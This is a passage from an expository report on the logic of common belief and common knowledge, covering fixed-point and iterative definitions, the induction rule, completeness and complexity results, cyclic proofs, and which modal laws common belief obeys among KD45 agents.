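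One repair is to define C p by the full iteration, continued through the ordinals until it stops, and another is to use belief-closed propositions. Lismont and Mongin prove that these two definitions are equivalent in all monotone neighbourhood models, and note that the second looks much simpler. *Common Belief in Monotonic Epistemic Logic* (Heifetz, 1995) proposes generally less restrictive axioms. The corresponding iteration can also continue past the finite levels, and Heifetz proves it equivalent to Monderer and Samet's kind of definition. In K and all stronger systems, the alternative sets of axioms coincide.

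Even with infinitely long formulas, the fixed-point and iterative notions of common belief can still differ. *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (Heifetz, 1999) adds such formulas to epistemic logic, along with a common belief operator governed by fixed-point axioms. In the version based on K, common belief is provably equivalent to the conjunction of all the finite levels. In the version that assumes only monotonicity, common belief implies every level, including those numbered by infinite ordinals, but no level implies common belief. Heifetz concludes that the fixed-point notion is more powerful.

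The gap also affects the earlier argument against compactness. That argument used the set containing "not C p" and every level of belief in p, which has no Kripke model. The set does have a neighbourhood model, since all its formulas are true in case 1 of the dinner example. The argument therefore does not carry over to logics that assume only monotonicity, and in 1995 Lismont and Mongin knew of no other proof that compactness fails for these logics.

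### Shared situations and shared evidence

In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), the logician Jon Barwise distinguishes the infinite list, the fixed point and a *shared environment*, and argues, against the usual view, that no two of them are equivalent. He considers the fixed point the best analysis of the ordinary notion, and the shared environment helpful for explaining how people use common knowledge. He thinks the assumptions needed to make the list equivalent to the fixed point are false for knowledge, but less implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations.

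In his theory, a situation is a set of pieces of information. Some are basic facts, such as that a player holds a certain card. Others record that an agent knows some situation. Let s0 be the situation that the players are to share. The shared situation s then satisfies the equation

s = {agent a knows s0 and s together, for each agent a}.

The situation s appears inside its own members, which ordinary set theory forbids. Barwise therefore uses a set theory that permits such loops and gives every equation of this kind exactly one solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was making precise an account that Gilbert Harman gave informally in 1977.

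Lismont translates these situations into neighbourhood models and proves that common knowledge in Barwise's sense matches the iteration through the ordinals. The translation also shows why the list is too weak. An agent knows a proposition if at least one of the situations the agent knows supports it. An agent may therefore know two propositions without knowing their conjunction, because no single situation the agent knows has to support both.

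Even agents who can combine any finite number of beliefs may fail to combine infinitely many. Van Benthem and Sarenac model such agents with *topologies*, which can be read as collections of possible pieces of evidence. An agent knows p at a world if some piece of evidence available there guarantees p. Any two pieces of evidence combine into a third, but infinitely many may not combine into one. They report that the infinite list and the fixed point are not equivalent in these models.

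Rows like the one in the number puzzle show how this happens. Suppose there is a row for each number n, with levels 1 to n of p holding at its first world and level n + 1 failing there. The first arrow between worlds in each row is Bob's. There is also a separate world x where p is true. At x, Bob has evidence that the world is x. For any n, Ann has evidence there that the world is either x or the start of a row numbered n or higher, but none of her evidence excludes all the rows at once.

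Every level of knowledge of p holds at x. Ann can know that level k holds from the evidence that excludes all rows numbered below k, since level k holds at the start of every remaining row. But p is not common knowledge at the start of any row, and no piece of Ann's evidence excludes every row. So she does not know that p is common knowledge, and x does not belong to the fixed point.

The definitions are equivalent in Kripke models. Many logicians treat this as a technical convenience, but van Benthem and Sarenac suggest it may be a sign that these models are too weak to express a relevant distinction. In their topological models, the fixed-point version of common knowledge arises when the members of a group share a piece of evidence, which is similar to Barwise's shared environment.

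### Without monotonicity

All of these fixed-point definitions assume that agents believe whatever follows from a single belief. Without this assumption, there may be no fixed point. For example, a model could have a single world, where p is true, and an agent who believes a contradiction and nothing else. If X contains the world, the agent does not believe "p and X", so F(X) is empty. If X is empty, "p and X" is a contradiction, which the agent does believe, so F(X) contains the world, and neither choice of X is a fixed point.

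*Formalizing common belief with no underlying assumption on individual beliefs* (Fukuda, 2020) avoids the problem by placing the requirement on particular events instead of on the players. A *common basis* is an event such that, whenever it is true, every player believes all of its logical consequences. The players commonly believe an event when a common basis implies that everybody believes that event. They must draw the consequences of the basis, but they need not be good reasoners in general. The definition includes earlier definitions for monotone beliefs as special cases, and it reduces to common knowledge if the players' beliefs are true.

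Fukuda prefers this definition because of its consequences in game theory. An action is *strictly dominated* if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. If players commonly believe that everyone is rational, the standard conclusion is that they choose only actions that remain after we delete all strictly dominated actions, then delete those that have become dominated, and so on. With Fukuda's definition, unlike other definitions, this conclusion holds even for players whose beliefs are not monotone.

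## How does induction prove that something is common belief?

If everybody believes "p and X" at every world in some set X, then p is common belief throughout X. Logicians turn this fact about models into a proof rule. They add two principles about C to the usual ones about individual belief.

- *Fixed-point axiom*: C p implies E(p and C p).
- *Induction rule*: from "p implies E(q and p)", infer "p implies C q".

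We can use the axiom to derive what follows from a common belief. If Ann and Bob commonly believe that the dinner is on, then each believes that it is on and that they commonly believe it. Applying the axiom again to C p inside those beliefs gives level 2, then level 3, and so on. But the axiom alone can never establish that a group has a common belief, because it would hold even if C p were false everywhere, just as the empty set solves the equation X = E(p and X). The induction rule makes this possible by letting us infer C q from something that does not mention C.

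Marti and Studer's *The Proof Theory of Common Knowledge* combines the two principles with ordinary propositional logic, principle K, and the rule that agents believe every provable formula. The resulting system proves exactly the formulas that are true in every Kripke model. Adding D, 4 and 5 gives a system for KD45. The paper calls its operator C common knowledge, but C starts at level 1 and can hold of a false formula, so it is what this report calls common belief.

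### Why the rule is sound

The premise of the rule must be true at every world, not only the current one. In the five-world row from the number puzzle, p and E p are both true at w0, so "p implies E(p and p)" is true there. But p is not common belief at w0. The premise is false at w3, where p is true but Bob considers it possible that Ann has 0.

Suppose "p implies E(q and p)" is true at every world of a model. Then we can show by induction on k that p implies E^k(q and p) at every world.

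1. For k = 1, this is the premise itself.
2. Suppose it holds for k, and take any world where p is true. By the premise, everybody there believes "q and p". At every world the agents consider possible, p is therefore true, and so E^k(q and p) is true as well. Everybody thus believes E^k(q and p), which is E^(k+1)(q and p).

So wherever p is true, every level of belief in q holds, which means C q is true. This induction covers infinitely many levels, but we use it to reason about models. A formal proof that uses the rule goes directly from the premise to the conclusion.

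### A fire alarm

Suppose a fire alarm rings in an office. Let a be "the alarm is ringing" and f be "there is a fire". The proof that the staff commonly believe there is a fire takes four lines.

1. a implies E a. (Assumption: whenever the alarm rings, everybody believes that it is ringing.)
2. a implies E f. (Assumption: whenever the alarm rings, everybody believes there is a fire.)
3. a implies E(f and a). (From lines 1 and 2, because agents combine their beliefs.)
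4. a implies C f. (From line 3, by the induction rule.)

Nothing here requires a real fire. If someone has burnt the toast, the staff commonly believe something false.

Line 1 assumes more than it seems to, because it has to hold at every world. Suppose Ann and Bob both hear the alarm, but Bob considers it possible that Ann is wearing headphones. Line 1 is then true at the actual world but false at a world that Bob considers possible, so we cannot use the rule. Everybody must notice the alarm, believe that everybody notices it, believe that everybody believes this, and so on. Line 1 covers all of these requirements because it holds at every world. The rule therefore only carries over to the fire what the staff already take for granted about the alarm.

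Even so, the rule saves a lot of work. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) introduces a similar rule for a variant of common knowledge because checking infinitely many conditions is laborious.

### Common belief about common belief

We can also use the rule to prove that if a group commonly believes p, then it commonly believes that it commonly believes p. To do this, we put C p in both places in the rule, as Herzig and Perrotin (2020) do for common knowledge in *On the axiomatisation of common knowledge*.

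1. C p implies E(p and C p). (Fixed-point axiom.)
2. E(p and C p) implies E C p. (Agents who believe a conjunction believe each part.)
3. C p implies E(C p and C p). (From lines 1 and 2, since "C p and C p" is just C p.)
4. C p implies C C p. (From line 3, by the induction rule.)

The proof does not assume that beliefs are true, or that agents who believe something also believe that they believe it. Even in K, where individual belief may lack this second property, anything that is common belief is also commonly believed to be common belief.

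### Induction as an axiom

We can also write the principle as a single formula, in which the assumption about what everybody takes for granted becomes explicit:

E p and C(p implies E p) together imply C p.

If E p is true at the current world, p is true at every world one arrow away. By the other condition, if p is true at a reachable world, it is also true at every world one arrow further on.

Many texts on common knowledge start the induction with p instead of E p. Marti and Studer point out that this version is unsound when C does not guarantee truth. Suppose the dinner is on, but Ann and Bob both believe that it is off. From the actual world, their arrows lead only to a world where the dinner is off, and that world has only loops. "If the dinner is on, everybody believes it" is true at that world because the dinner is off there. So the dinner is on, and Ann and Bob commonly believe this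 conditional, but they do not commonly believe that the dinner is on.

The axiom and the rule are equally strong. To derive the axiom from the rule, let s be the axiom's left-hand side, "E p and C(p implies E p)".

1. s implies E p. (This is the first half of s.)
2. s implies E((p implies E p) and C(p implies E p)). (Fixed-point axiom, applied to the second half of s.)
3. s implies E(p and s). (Combine the beliefs in lines 1 and 2. Whoever believes p and "p implies E p" also believes E p.)
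4. s implies C p. (From line 3, by the induction rule.)

In the other direction, suppose we have proved that p implies E(q and p), and let t be "q and p". Since t implies p, it also implies E t, and because we can prove this conditional, it is common belief. Whenever p is true, E t is true, so the axiom gives C t, from which C q follows. This argument assumes that every provable formula is common belief and that common belief carries over from premises to conclusions. Marti and Studer therefore include both principles in the system that uses the axiom, whereas the rule suffices to prove them.

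### An axiom that works only for knowledge

Induction seems natural when we reason about time, because moments follow one another like the natural numbers. Herzig and Perrotin find it much harder to read as a principle about knowledge. Textbooks often explain the rule by saying that p "indicates" q to everybody. Herzig and Perrotin reply that the equivalent axiom mentions only one proposition, so it cannot be about one proposition indicating another. They propose a different axiom:

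C(E p or E not-p) implies (C p or C not-p).

If it is common knowledge that everybody knows whether p is true, then it is common knowledge whether p is true. This follows because knowledge must be correct. If everybody at a world knows whether p is true, then p has the same truth value there as at every world one arrow away. When this holds at the current world and at every reachable world, p keeps the same truth value along every path from the current world.

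The axiom is sound for every logic of individual knowledge that includes principle T. In S5 it can also replace the induction axiom, provided that we keep the principles that C p implies E p and C C p. S5 matters because its arrows run in both directions. If no arrow leads from a p-world to a world where p is false, then none leads back, so everybody knows whether p. Herzig and Perrotin conjecture that their axiom is too weak to replace induction when individual knowledge obeys only K and T.

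The axiom is false for belief, so common belief still needs the induction principle. Herzig and Perrotin show that the axiom fails with an example of a misunderstanding. Suppose a friend mumbles something about the dinner. Ann hears that it is on, Bob hears that it is off, and each assumes that the other heard the same. Ann's only arrow from the actual world leads to a world where the dinner is on and everybody believes so. Bob's leads to a world where it is off and everybody believes so. These are the only reachable worlds, and at both of them everybody agrees about the dinner. Ann and Bob therefore commonly believe that they agree, but they have no common belief about whether the dinner is on.

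### From a consistent formula to a finite model

A proof system is *weakly complete* if it proves every formula that is true in all models. Equivalently, every *consistent* formula, meaning one whose negation the system cannot prove, is true at some world of some model.

For logics without C, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, build one huge model in which every consistent formula is true at some world. Each world is a consistent set of formulas to which no other formula can be added without making it inconsistent. This construction fails when the language includes C, because one of the sets contains every level of belief in p together with "not C p". All the levels would hold at that world, so C p would be true there, although the set contains its negation.

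The remedy is to build a smaller model for one formula at a time.

1. List the subformulas of the given formula. For each C q among them, add "q and C q" and, for every agent i, B_i(q and C q).
2. Take as worlds all consistent sets that contain, for each formula on the list, either the formula or its negation. With m formulas on the list, there are at most 2^m worlds.
3. Draw an arrow for agent i from V to W if W contains q whenever V contains B_i q. (For KD45, V and W must also contain the same formulas about what i believes.)
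4. Show that each formula on the list is true at exactly the worlds that contain it.

Step 4 is difficult only for C q. If V contains C q, then by the fixed-point axiom every world one arrow away contains both q and C q, and therefore so does every reachable world. If V contains "not C q", we need induction to show that a path leads to a world without q.

Suppose there were no such path. Each world is a finite set, so we can write it as one conjunction. Let s be the disjunction of the conjunctions for V and all the worlds reachable from it. Every arrow from these worlds leads to one of them, and the world it reaches contains q. The system can therefore prove that s implies E(q and s), and the rule gives "s implies C q". Since V's own conjunction implies s, it also implies C q. But V contains "not C q", so V would be inconsistent. So the path must exist. The argument works only because s is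 finite, which is why the list of formulas had to be finite.

Fagin and colleagues observe that a limit on the size of models lets us determine whether a formula is provable by checking every model up to that size, without constructing a proof. This algorithm works only in principle. Even for a formula of length 20, the limit is about a million worlds, and each agent's relation on that many worlds could take any of about 2^(10^12) forms.

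*Strong completeness* requires every consistent set of formulas, including infinite sets, to have a model. No sound system with finite proofs can achieve this for C, because compactness fails. The set containing "not C p" and every level of belief in p is consistent in such a system but has no model. As Lorini and Rapion note for their logic of common belief, weak completeness is therefore the strongest result possible.

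### The price of adding C

Satisfiability checking means deciding whether any model makes a formula true. Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A guide to completeness and complexity for modal logics of knowledge and belief*, classified the difficulty of this problem using three standard complexity classes. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

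| Logic of individual belief or knowledge | Agents | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD45, S5 | 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| K, T, S4, S5, KD45 | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

C makes no difference in KD45 or S5 with one agent, because C p is equivalent to B p. With two or more agents, C makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm either, but nobody has proved it.

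Without C, the truth of a formula of modal depth d at a world depends only on worlds within d arrows of it, so an algorithm can search possible models one path at a time and keep only the current path in memory. Adding C lets even a short formula impose a condition on every reachable world, however far away.

For example, let 20 propositions be the binary digits of a counter. Consider a formula with these parts:

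- The counter reads 0.
- If the reading is even, Ann believes that it is one higher.
- If the reading is odd and below the maximum, Bob believes that it is one higher.
- The group commonly believes the two conditionals.

This formula has a KD45 model, but every model of it contains a path through all 2^20 readings, so it has more than a million worlds. Each extra digit doubles the number of worlds needed, while the length of the formula grows at most with the square of the number of digits.

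The difficulty comes from combining long paths with branching. A long path alone would keep the problem within PSPACE, because an algorithm could follow it while remembering only the current reading. To add branching, we can let worlds stand for positions in a two-player game and use C to impose the rules at every reachable position. A model of the formula is then a winning strategy, with a branch for every move the opponent might make. Deciding who can win such games takes exponential time in general.

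Exponential time is also enough to check satisfiability. An algorithm can start with all the sets of formulas from the finite-model construction and repeatedly delete any set that lacks a world it requires, such as a set containing "not C q" with no path to a world without q. Each round deletes at least one set, so the process ends after at most 2^m rounds. Halpern and Shore extend exponential-time procedures to infinitely many agents, as long as we can tell how many agents belong to one group but not to another. Lorini and Rapion keep satisfiability checking in PSPACE by using a stronger operator for explicit common belief.

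### Proofs that do not need a guess

The induction rule can be hard to use because, to prove C q, we have to find a suitable p, often called an *invariant*, which may not appear in the statement we want to prove. Suppose the office has an alarm on each floor and nobody can tell them apart by ear. We want to show that when the third-floor alarm rings, the staff commonly believe there is a fire. "The third-floor alarm is ringing" cannot be the invariant, because the staff do not believe that it is the third-floor alarm. "Some alarm is ringing" works, but we have to come up with it ourselves. In the completeness proof, the invariant was a disjunction that could have exponentially many parts.

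This is a serious problem for automatic proof search. Proof theorists prefer systems in which a program can start from the goal and break it into smaller pieces. The *cut rule* prevents this because it allows a proof to pass through any lemma, and the program would have to guess which one. According to Marti and Studer, Alberucci and Jäger showed in 2005 that a system with the induction rule is incomplete without cut. They replaced the induction rule with an *ω-rule*, which infers C q from the infinitely many premises E q, E^2 q, E^3 q and so on. This system needs neither invariants nor cuts, but its proofs can be infinite. *Models for the common knowledge logic* presents a finitary system and one with an ω-rule as equivalent, so the ω-rule proves no new formulas.

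Alberucci and Jäger used models to show that every valid formula has a cut-free proof, but they did not show how to turn a proof with cuts into one without them. The usual method moves each cut upwards, past the other rules, until it disappears. But the rule that introduces B_i acts on everything in its line, so moving a cut past it puts belief operators on formulas that should not have them. Brünnler and Studer solved this in 2009 by allowing lines of a proof to contain other lines, so that a rule can act on one part of a line without changing the rest. *Nested Sequents* (2010) sets out the method and transfers the result to Alberucci and Jäger's original system.

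There are two main ways to make these proofs finite. In one, Jäger and colleagues use the limit on the size of models to reduce the ω-rule to finitely many premises. The number of premises is still exponential in the length of the formulas. It also depends on every formula in the line, and Marti and Studer note that this dependence prevents the usual proof-theoretic methods from working.

The other way is to use a *cyclic proof*, which loops back on itself. In the example with several alarms, let s be "the third-floor alarm is ringing" and a be "some alarm is ringing". As before, a implies both E a and E f.

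1. To prove that s implies C f, unfold C f. We now need "s implies E f" and "s implies E C f".
2. Since s implies a, it implies E f.
3. When s is true, everybody believes a. For "s implies E C f", it is therefore enough to prove that a implies C f.
4. Unfold C f again. The part about E f is an assumption. When a is true, everybody believes a, so for E C f it is again enough to prove that a implies C f. This is the goal we already had in step 3, so the proof loops back to it and stops.

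The search has found the invariant a without guessing. The loop is sound because each pass unfolds C f. If "a implies C f" were false at some world where a is true, there would be a shortest path from that world to one where f is false. After the first arrow of that path, a would still be true and the remaining path would be one arrow shorter. Each pass around the loop would shorten the path again, which cannot go on forever. A loop that never unfolded C f would be circular reasoning, because it would not shorten the path.

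Marti and Studer describe a proof system that allows infinite branches if each one keeps unfolding the same common belief. Other logicians have made such proofs finite by adding annotations that detect good loops, but even simple facts about the annotated systems are hard to prove. Marti and Studer still list finding a well-behaved finitary system as an open problem. They suspect that the difficulty is related to the failure of *interpolation*, which means that one formula with C can imply another even though no formula in their shared vocabulary both follows from the first and implies the second.

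Recent work extends cyclic proofs to *intuitionistic* logic, which does not assume that every proposition is either true or false. Jäger and Marti introduced models for this setting in *Intuitionistic common knowledge or belief* (2015). In Zenger's *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026), worlds represent stages of growing information, and whatever an agent knows at one stage, the agent still knows at later ones. Zenger gives cyclic systems for models with no special conditions on the agents' arrows and for models satisfying T, S4 or S5. This work builds on a dissertation, *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2025).

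Zenger also shows that a computer can search for these proofs by solving a *parity game*, in which two players move a token around a finite graph, possibly forever, and the winner depends on the numbers on the positions they keep revisiting. The search takes at most exponential time in all four cases. Zenger proves that the validity problem for S5 is EXPTIME-complete, as it is in classical logic. These systems use the reflexive version of C, so whatever is commonly known is true, and they do not cover KD45.

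## Which logical laws does common belief itself obey?

The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule describe common belief through the beliefs of individuals. We can also treat the group as another believer and ask which laws C obeys on its own. If every member's beliefs obey KD45, does common belief obey it too?

When individual belief obeys KD45, common belief (C) obeys K, D and 4, but not always 5. The induction rule gives K and 4 for C, and 4 holds for C even when it fails for individual belief. D holds because every agent has an arrow from every world, so some world is always reachable. Since p and not-p cannot both be true at that world, a group never commonly believes both.

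### Negative introspection fails

Principle 5 is also called *negative introspection*. For C, it would mean that whenever a group does not commonly believe p, it commonly believes that it does not. The earlier example of the friend who mumbled the dinner invitation is a counterexample, because Ann and Bob heard opposite things and each assumes that they agree.

Let s be the actual world. At s, Ann considers only t possible, where the dinner is on, and Bob considers only u possible, where it is off. At t, both consider only t possible, and at u, both consider only u possible. As before, p is "the dinner is on".

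| World | p | C p | Ann believes C p | Bob believes C p | C(not C p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | true or false | false | true | false | false |
| t | true | true | true | true | false |
| u | false | false | false | false | true |

At s, p is not common belief, because u is reachable and p is false there. But Ann believes at s that p is common belief, because C p is true at t. So the group lacks even level 1 of the belief that p is not common belief. In *Group Belief*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2020) use the same model to show that the transitive closure need not be Euclidean, because it has arrows from s to t and from s to u, but none from t to u.

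This cannot happen in S5, where every arrow has a matching reverse arrow. If paths lead from s to t and from s to u, we can follow the first backwards from t to s and then take the second to u. Common knowledge therefore satisfies every law of S5.

Ågotnes and Wáng work out what common belief (C) inherits from other logics of individual belief. Their list includes principle B, the principle that if p is false, the agent believes that they do not believe p. B corresponds to two-way arrows. C obeys K in every case.

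| Principles of individual belief | Principles of common belief |
|---|---|
| none besides K | 4 |
| D | D, 4 |
| 4, 5 | 4 |
| D, 4, 5 (KD45) | D, 4 |
| T | T, 4 |
| D, B | T, 4, 5 (S5) |
| T, 4, 5 (S5) | T, 4, 5 (S5) |

When each agent's beliefs obey D and B, common belief obeys stronger laws than the individual beliefs do. D gives each agent an arrow from every world, and B provides an arrow back, so every world is reachable from itself. When the agents' beliefs obey KD45, common belief obeys weaker laws than theirs, and Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that it is then, strictly speaking, not belief.

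### The group trusts its own common beliefs

The table covers only the standard principles, and C might obey others. One of them is

C(C p implies p).

A group commonly believes that if p is common belief, then p is true. This is because every reachable world in a KD45 model is accessible from itself, so if C p is true there, p is true there too. The group may still be wrong about this, as the two diners who trusted the joking cook were.

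KD4, the logic with only K, D and 4, does not prove the law C(C p implies p). A counterexample has three worlds, w, v and u, and interprets C by a single relation with arrows from w to v and u, from v to u, and from u to itself. This relation is serial and transitive, so all the laws of KD4 hold. If p is true only at u, then C p is true at v but p is false there. Since w has an arrow to v, the law fails at w.

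Ågotnes credits the observation to the economist Giacomo Bonanno. The logician Andreas Herzig then asked whether KD4 and this law together completely describe common belief among KD45 agents. He conjectured that they do, and reportedly called the question "the most important open problem in epistemic logic". In a volume for Herzig's 65th birthday, Ågotnes showed that the conjecture is false for any fixed number of agents greater than one, because common belief then obeys one more law, which depends on the number of agents.

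### A law that depends on the number of agents

Call a proposition *open* at a world if it is true at some world reachable from there. In symbols, q is open when "not C not-q" is true, which we can shorten to Ĉ q. For two agents, the law is:

If Ĉ q_1, Ĉ q_2 and Ĉ q_3 are all true, then some reachable world makes at least two of them true.

If three propositions are open now, two of them are still open in some reachable world. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two of three objects placed in two boxes share a box.

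1. Since the three propositions are open at s, there is a path from s to a world where q_1 is true, another to a world where q_2 is true, and a third to a world where q_3 is true.
2. The first arrow of each path belongs to Ann or Bob, so two of the paths start with an arrow of the same agent. Suppose that Ann's arrows start the paths for q_1 and q_2, and lead to v_1 and v_2.
3. Ann's relation is Euclidean, so she also has an arrow from v_1 to v_2, and a loop at v_1.
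4. From v_1 we can continue along the path for q_1, or cross to v_2 and continue along the path for q_2. (If v_1 is already the end of its path, the loop leads back to it.) Both propositions are therefore open at v_1.

Suppose a third agent, Carol, is present when the friend mumbles again. Ann hears "breakfast", Bob hears "lunch" and Carol hears "dinner", and each assumes that the others heard the same word. Three arrows then lead from the actual world to three different worlds, one for each meal, and every arrow from those worlds is a loop. All three meals are open at the actual world, but only one is open at each world reachable from it.

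Common belief among three agents does obey the corresponding law for four open propositions. In general, with n agents, if n + 1 propositions are open, then there is a reachable world where at least two of them are open. The law for two agents can be stated equivalently without the new symbol: if two agents commonly believe that at least two of three propositions are common belief, then at least one of the three is common belief.

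The law for two agents contains no operator except C, yet it holds in every KD45 model with two agents and fails in some with three. If we leave the number of agents open, or allow infinitely many, no version of the law holds in all models. Ågotnes reports that KD4 with C(C p implies p) is complete in these cases, so Herzig's conjecture is correct for them.

### Why there are no further laws

Ågotnes proves that, for two agents, every law of C follows from KD4, C(C p implies p) and the law about three open propositions. The proof constructs a KD45 model for any formula consistent with these principles. It starts from a model with a single relation, for C. The principles ensure that this relation is serial and transitive and that every world with an incoming arrow has an arrow to itself. They also ensure that if a world has arrows to three others, it has an arrow to some world with arrows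 to two of those three.

We still have to divide the arrows between Ann and Bob. We cannot simply write a name on each arrow, because some arrows stand for a series of steps by different agents, and any two of Ann's arrows that leave the same world must lead into the same cluster.

Ågotnes solves this by splitting worlds. Suppose one of Ann's arrows leads to a world with five outgoing arrows. He replaces that world with five copies, connects all the copies with arrows for Ann, and gives each copy one of the five outgoing arrows, relabelled as Bob's. Each of Bob's arrows leads to another set of copies, connected by arrows for Bob, and each of those copies has one outgoing arrow for Ann. The names continue to alternate. From any copy, each agent's arrows now lead into a single cluster, but a path can still go wherever the original arrows led, after moving to the right copy. The copies can also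 reach one another, which changes nothing because the original world had a loop.

The starting world may have no loop, so this method may not work there. It may also have arrows to infinitely many worlds, but a finite formula needs only finitely many of them. While at least three remain, the law about open propositions guarantees a world with arrows to two of them. That world can replace both, since it reaches everything they reach. Once only two worlds remain, Ann gets an arrow to one and Bob to the other. With n agents, the process can stop at n worlds.

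The alternation requires at least two agents. A single agent's common belief is individual belief, so it obeys all of KD45. If the agents obey only K45, the same result holds without D.

Common belief loses more laws when we assume less about individual belief. In *The Topology of Common Belief*, Pearce and Uridia (2015) study two agents who obey K and 4 but need not obey D or 5. They prove that any formula that is not a law of this logic fails in some tree-shaped model where no world is reachable from itself. In such models, the group need not commonly believe that its common beliefs are true. For example, if the only arrow from w leads to v, no arrows leave v, and p is false at v, then C p is still true at v, so C(C p implies p) is false at w.

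### Which mistakes cause the failure?

Some groups of KD45 agents do satisfy negative introspection. Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, identify what their members must be like. Adding principle 5 for C to the axioms for KD45 agents is equivalent to adding this principle for every agent i:

B_i C p implies C p.

The condition is that nobody is ever wrong in believing that something is common belief. Ann violates it at s in the example of the mumbled invitation. Both directions of the equivalence have short proofs.

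1. *From principle 5 to the condition.* Suppose p is not common belief. By principle 5, the group commonly believes that it is not, so agent i believes this too. Since i's beliefs are consistent, i does not believe that p is common belief.
2. *From the condition to principle 5.* Suppose again that p is not common belief. By the condition, i does not believe that it is, and by individual negative introspection, i believes that they do not believe it. If p were common belief, i would believe that it was. So i can infer that p is not common belief. The same goes for every agent at every world where p is not common belief, and the induction rule then gives C(not C p).

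KD45 agents can believe that p is common belief when it is not, but they cannot make the opposite mistake. If p is common belief, everybody believes that it is, so nobody with consistent beliefs can believe that it is not.

Agents who satisfy the condition can still be wrong about a great deal. *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1995) gives an example of two people who always disagree. In an adapted version, there are two worlds, one where dinner is on and one where it is off. From both worlds, Ann's only arrow leads to "on" and Bob's only arrow leads to "off". One of them must be wrong about the dinner, but they commonly believe that they disagree. Both worlds are reachable from each world, so only propositions true at both are common belief, and neither person is mistaken about which propositions these are. Common belief therefore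 obeys all of KD45 in this example.

Ann and Bob disagree about the dinner in both examples, but after the mumbled invitation each thinks that the other agrees, and negative introspection fails. In general, negative introspection holds if agents are right about what the others believe. If Ann believes that p is common belief, she also believes that Bob believes this, and if she is right about him, he does. So everybody believes that p is common belief, which in KD45 implies that p is common belief.

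Agents don't have to be right about all of each other's beliefs, though. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs*, give a three-agent model where one agent wrongly believes that another believes p. Every world is reachable from every other, so only propositions true at all worlds are common belief, and no agent is wrong about those propositions.

The 1995 paper also gives a condition that looks weaker: if Ann believes that p is common belief, then Bob does not believe that p is false. For agents who obey D and 5, this too is equivalent to negative introspection for C. In terms of arrows, some world Bob considers possible must be reachable from a world Ann considers possible. Bob's possible worlds form a single cluster, so a path that enters the cluster can continue to all its worlds and to every world reachable from them. If Ann believes that p is common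 belief, p must therefore be true at all those worlds. The same holds for every other agent, so p really is common belief.

In S5, principle T makes these conditions unnecessary, because every belief is true, including beliefs about common belief. Bonanno and Nehring point out that T is a much stronger assumption about a group than about one person. For a group, it requires that nobody is mistaken and that this is common knowledge.

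### Combining knowledge and belief

The simplest way to relate common belief to common knowledge is to treat knowledge as true belief. Pearce and Uridia translate "agent i knows p" as "p and B_i p", and "p is common knowledge" as "p and C p". They prove that a formula is a law of common knowledge for two agents whose knowledge obeys S4 (K, T and 4, but not necessarily 5) exactly when its translation is a law of common belief for two agents whose beliefs obey K and 4.

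The operator "p and C p" uses the reflexive closure of the relation for C. For two or more KD45 agents, Ågotnes finds that this operator also obeys exactly S4. Principle 5 fails because common beliefs can be false. If a group commonly believes p and p is false, then "p and C p" is false, but the group commonly believes "p and C p".

Another approach gives each agent separate knowledge and belief operators. In a system that Kraus and Lehmann studied in 1988, knowledge obeys S5, belief obeys KD45, and two laws connect them: agents believe whatever they know, and when they believe something, they know that they believe it. Bonanno and Nehring (2000), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, examine whether these laws also hold for groups. Common knowledge still implies common belief, but a group can commonly believe something without commonly knowing that it does.

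In their example, a woman knows that she is an illegitimate child. A man mistakenly believes that she is legitimate and that the two of them commonly believe this. The model has one world where she is illegitimate and one where she is legitimate. He believes that the second is the actual world, but his knowledge does not rule out the first.

Negative introspection fails at the world where she is illegitimate, because he thinks "she is legitimate" is common belief when it is not. At the world where she is legitimate, "she is legitimate" is common belief, but he does not know this, since for all he knows she may have found out that she is illegitimate. So the group does not commonly know that it has this common belief.

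The two failures have a common source. Bonanno and Nehring call agents *cautious* if they believe that something is common belief only when they know that it is. They prove that the following three conditions are equivalent:

- It is common knowledge that the agents are cautious.
- It is common knowledge that common belief satisfies negative introspection.
- It is common knowledge that if the group commonly believes something, it commonly knows that it does.

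The words "it is common knowledge that" are essential. In the example, negative introspection holds at the world where she is legitimate, even though he is not cautious there.

If it is also common knowledge that all common beliefs are true, then common belief and common knowledge coincide. In that case, if there is still any difference between what an individual believes and knows, the agents disagree so severely that they could make unlimited gains by betting against each other. Bonanno and Nehring find the assumption that all common beliefs are true implausible. For a group of one, it would mean that the person knows everything they believe.

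Caution is more reasonable, but even rational people can stop being cautious when one of them learns something. Suppose that the man and the woman both took it for granted that she was legitimate, until she learned privately from her birth certificate that she was not. He now wrongly believes that her legitimacy is still common belief, although neither of them has reasoned badly. Bonanno and Nehring therefore consider caution a sensible requirement for people's initial beliefs, before they receive private information, but not for their beliefs at every later time.

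## Do agents with limited reasoning need every level?

KD45 agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so they can hold infinitely many beliefs without effort. People have to work out what follows, and most lose track after a few levels. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark therefore objected that common belief cannot describe what people have in mind, because it "requires an infinitely large mental capacity".

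Lederman quotes this objection but does not find it convincing. He knows, for every positive number n, that there are not exactly n unicorns. Nobody has considered these facts one at a time, but they all follow from the single belief that there are no unicorns. The objection loses its force if the levels of common belief also follow from something equally compact.

### A finite basis

For Lewis, the compact source is a public event. Suppose Ann and Bob are standing on a station platform when a loudspeaker announces that the last train will not run. The announcement is a basis for common belief if it meets these conditions:

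- Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that the announcement took place.
- The announcement indicates to both of them that they both have reason to believe this.
- The announcement indicates to both of them that the last train will not run.

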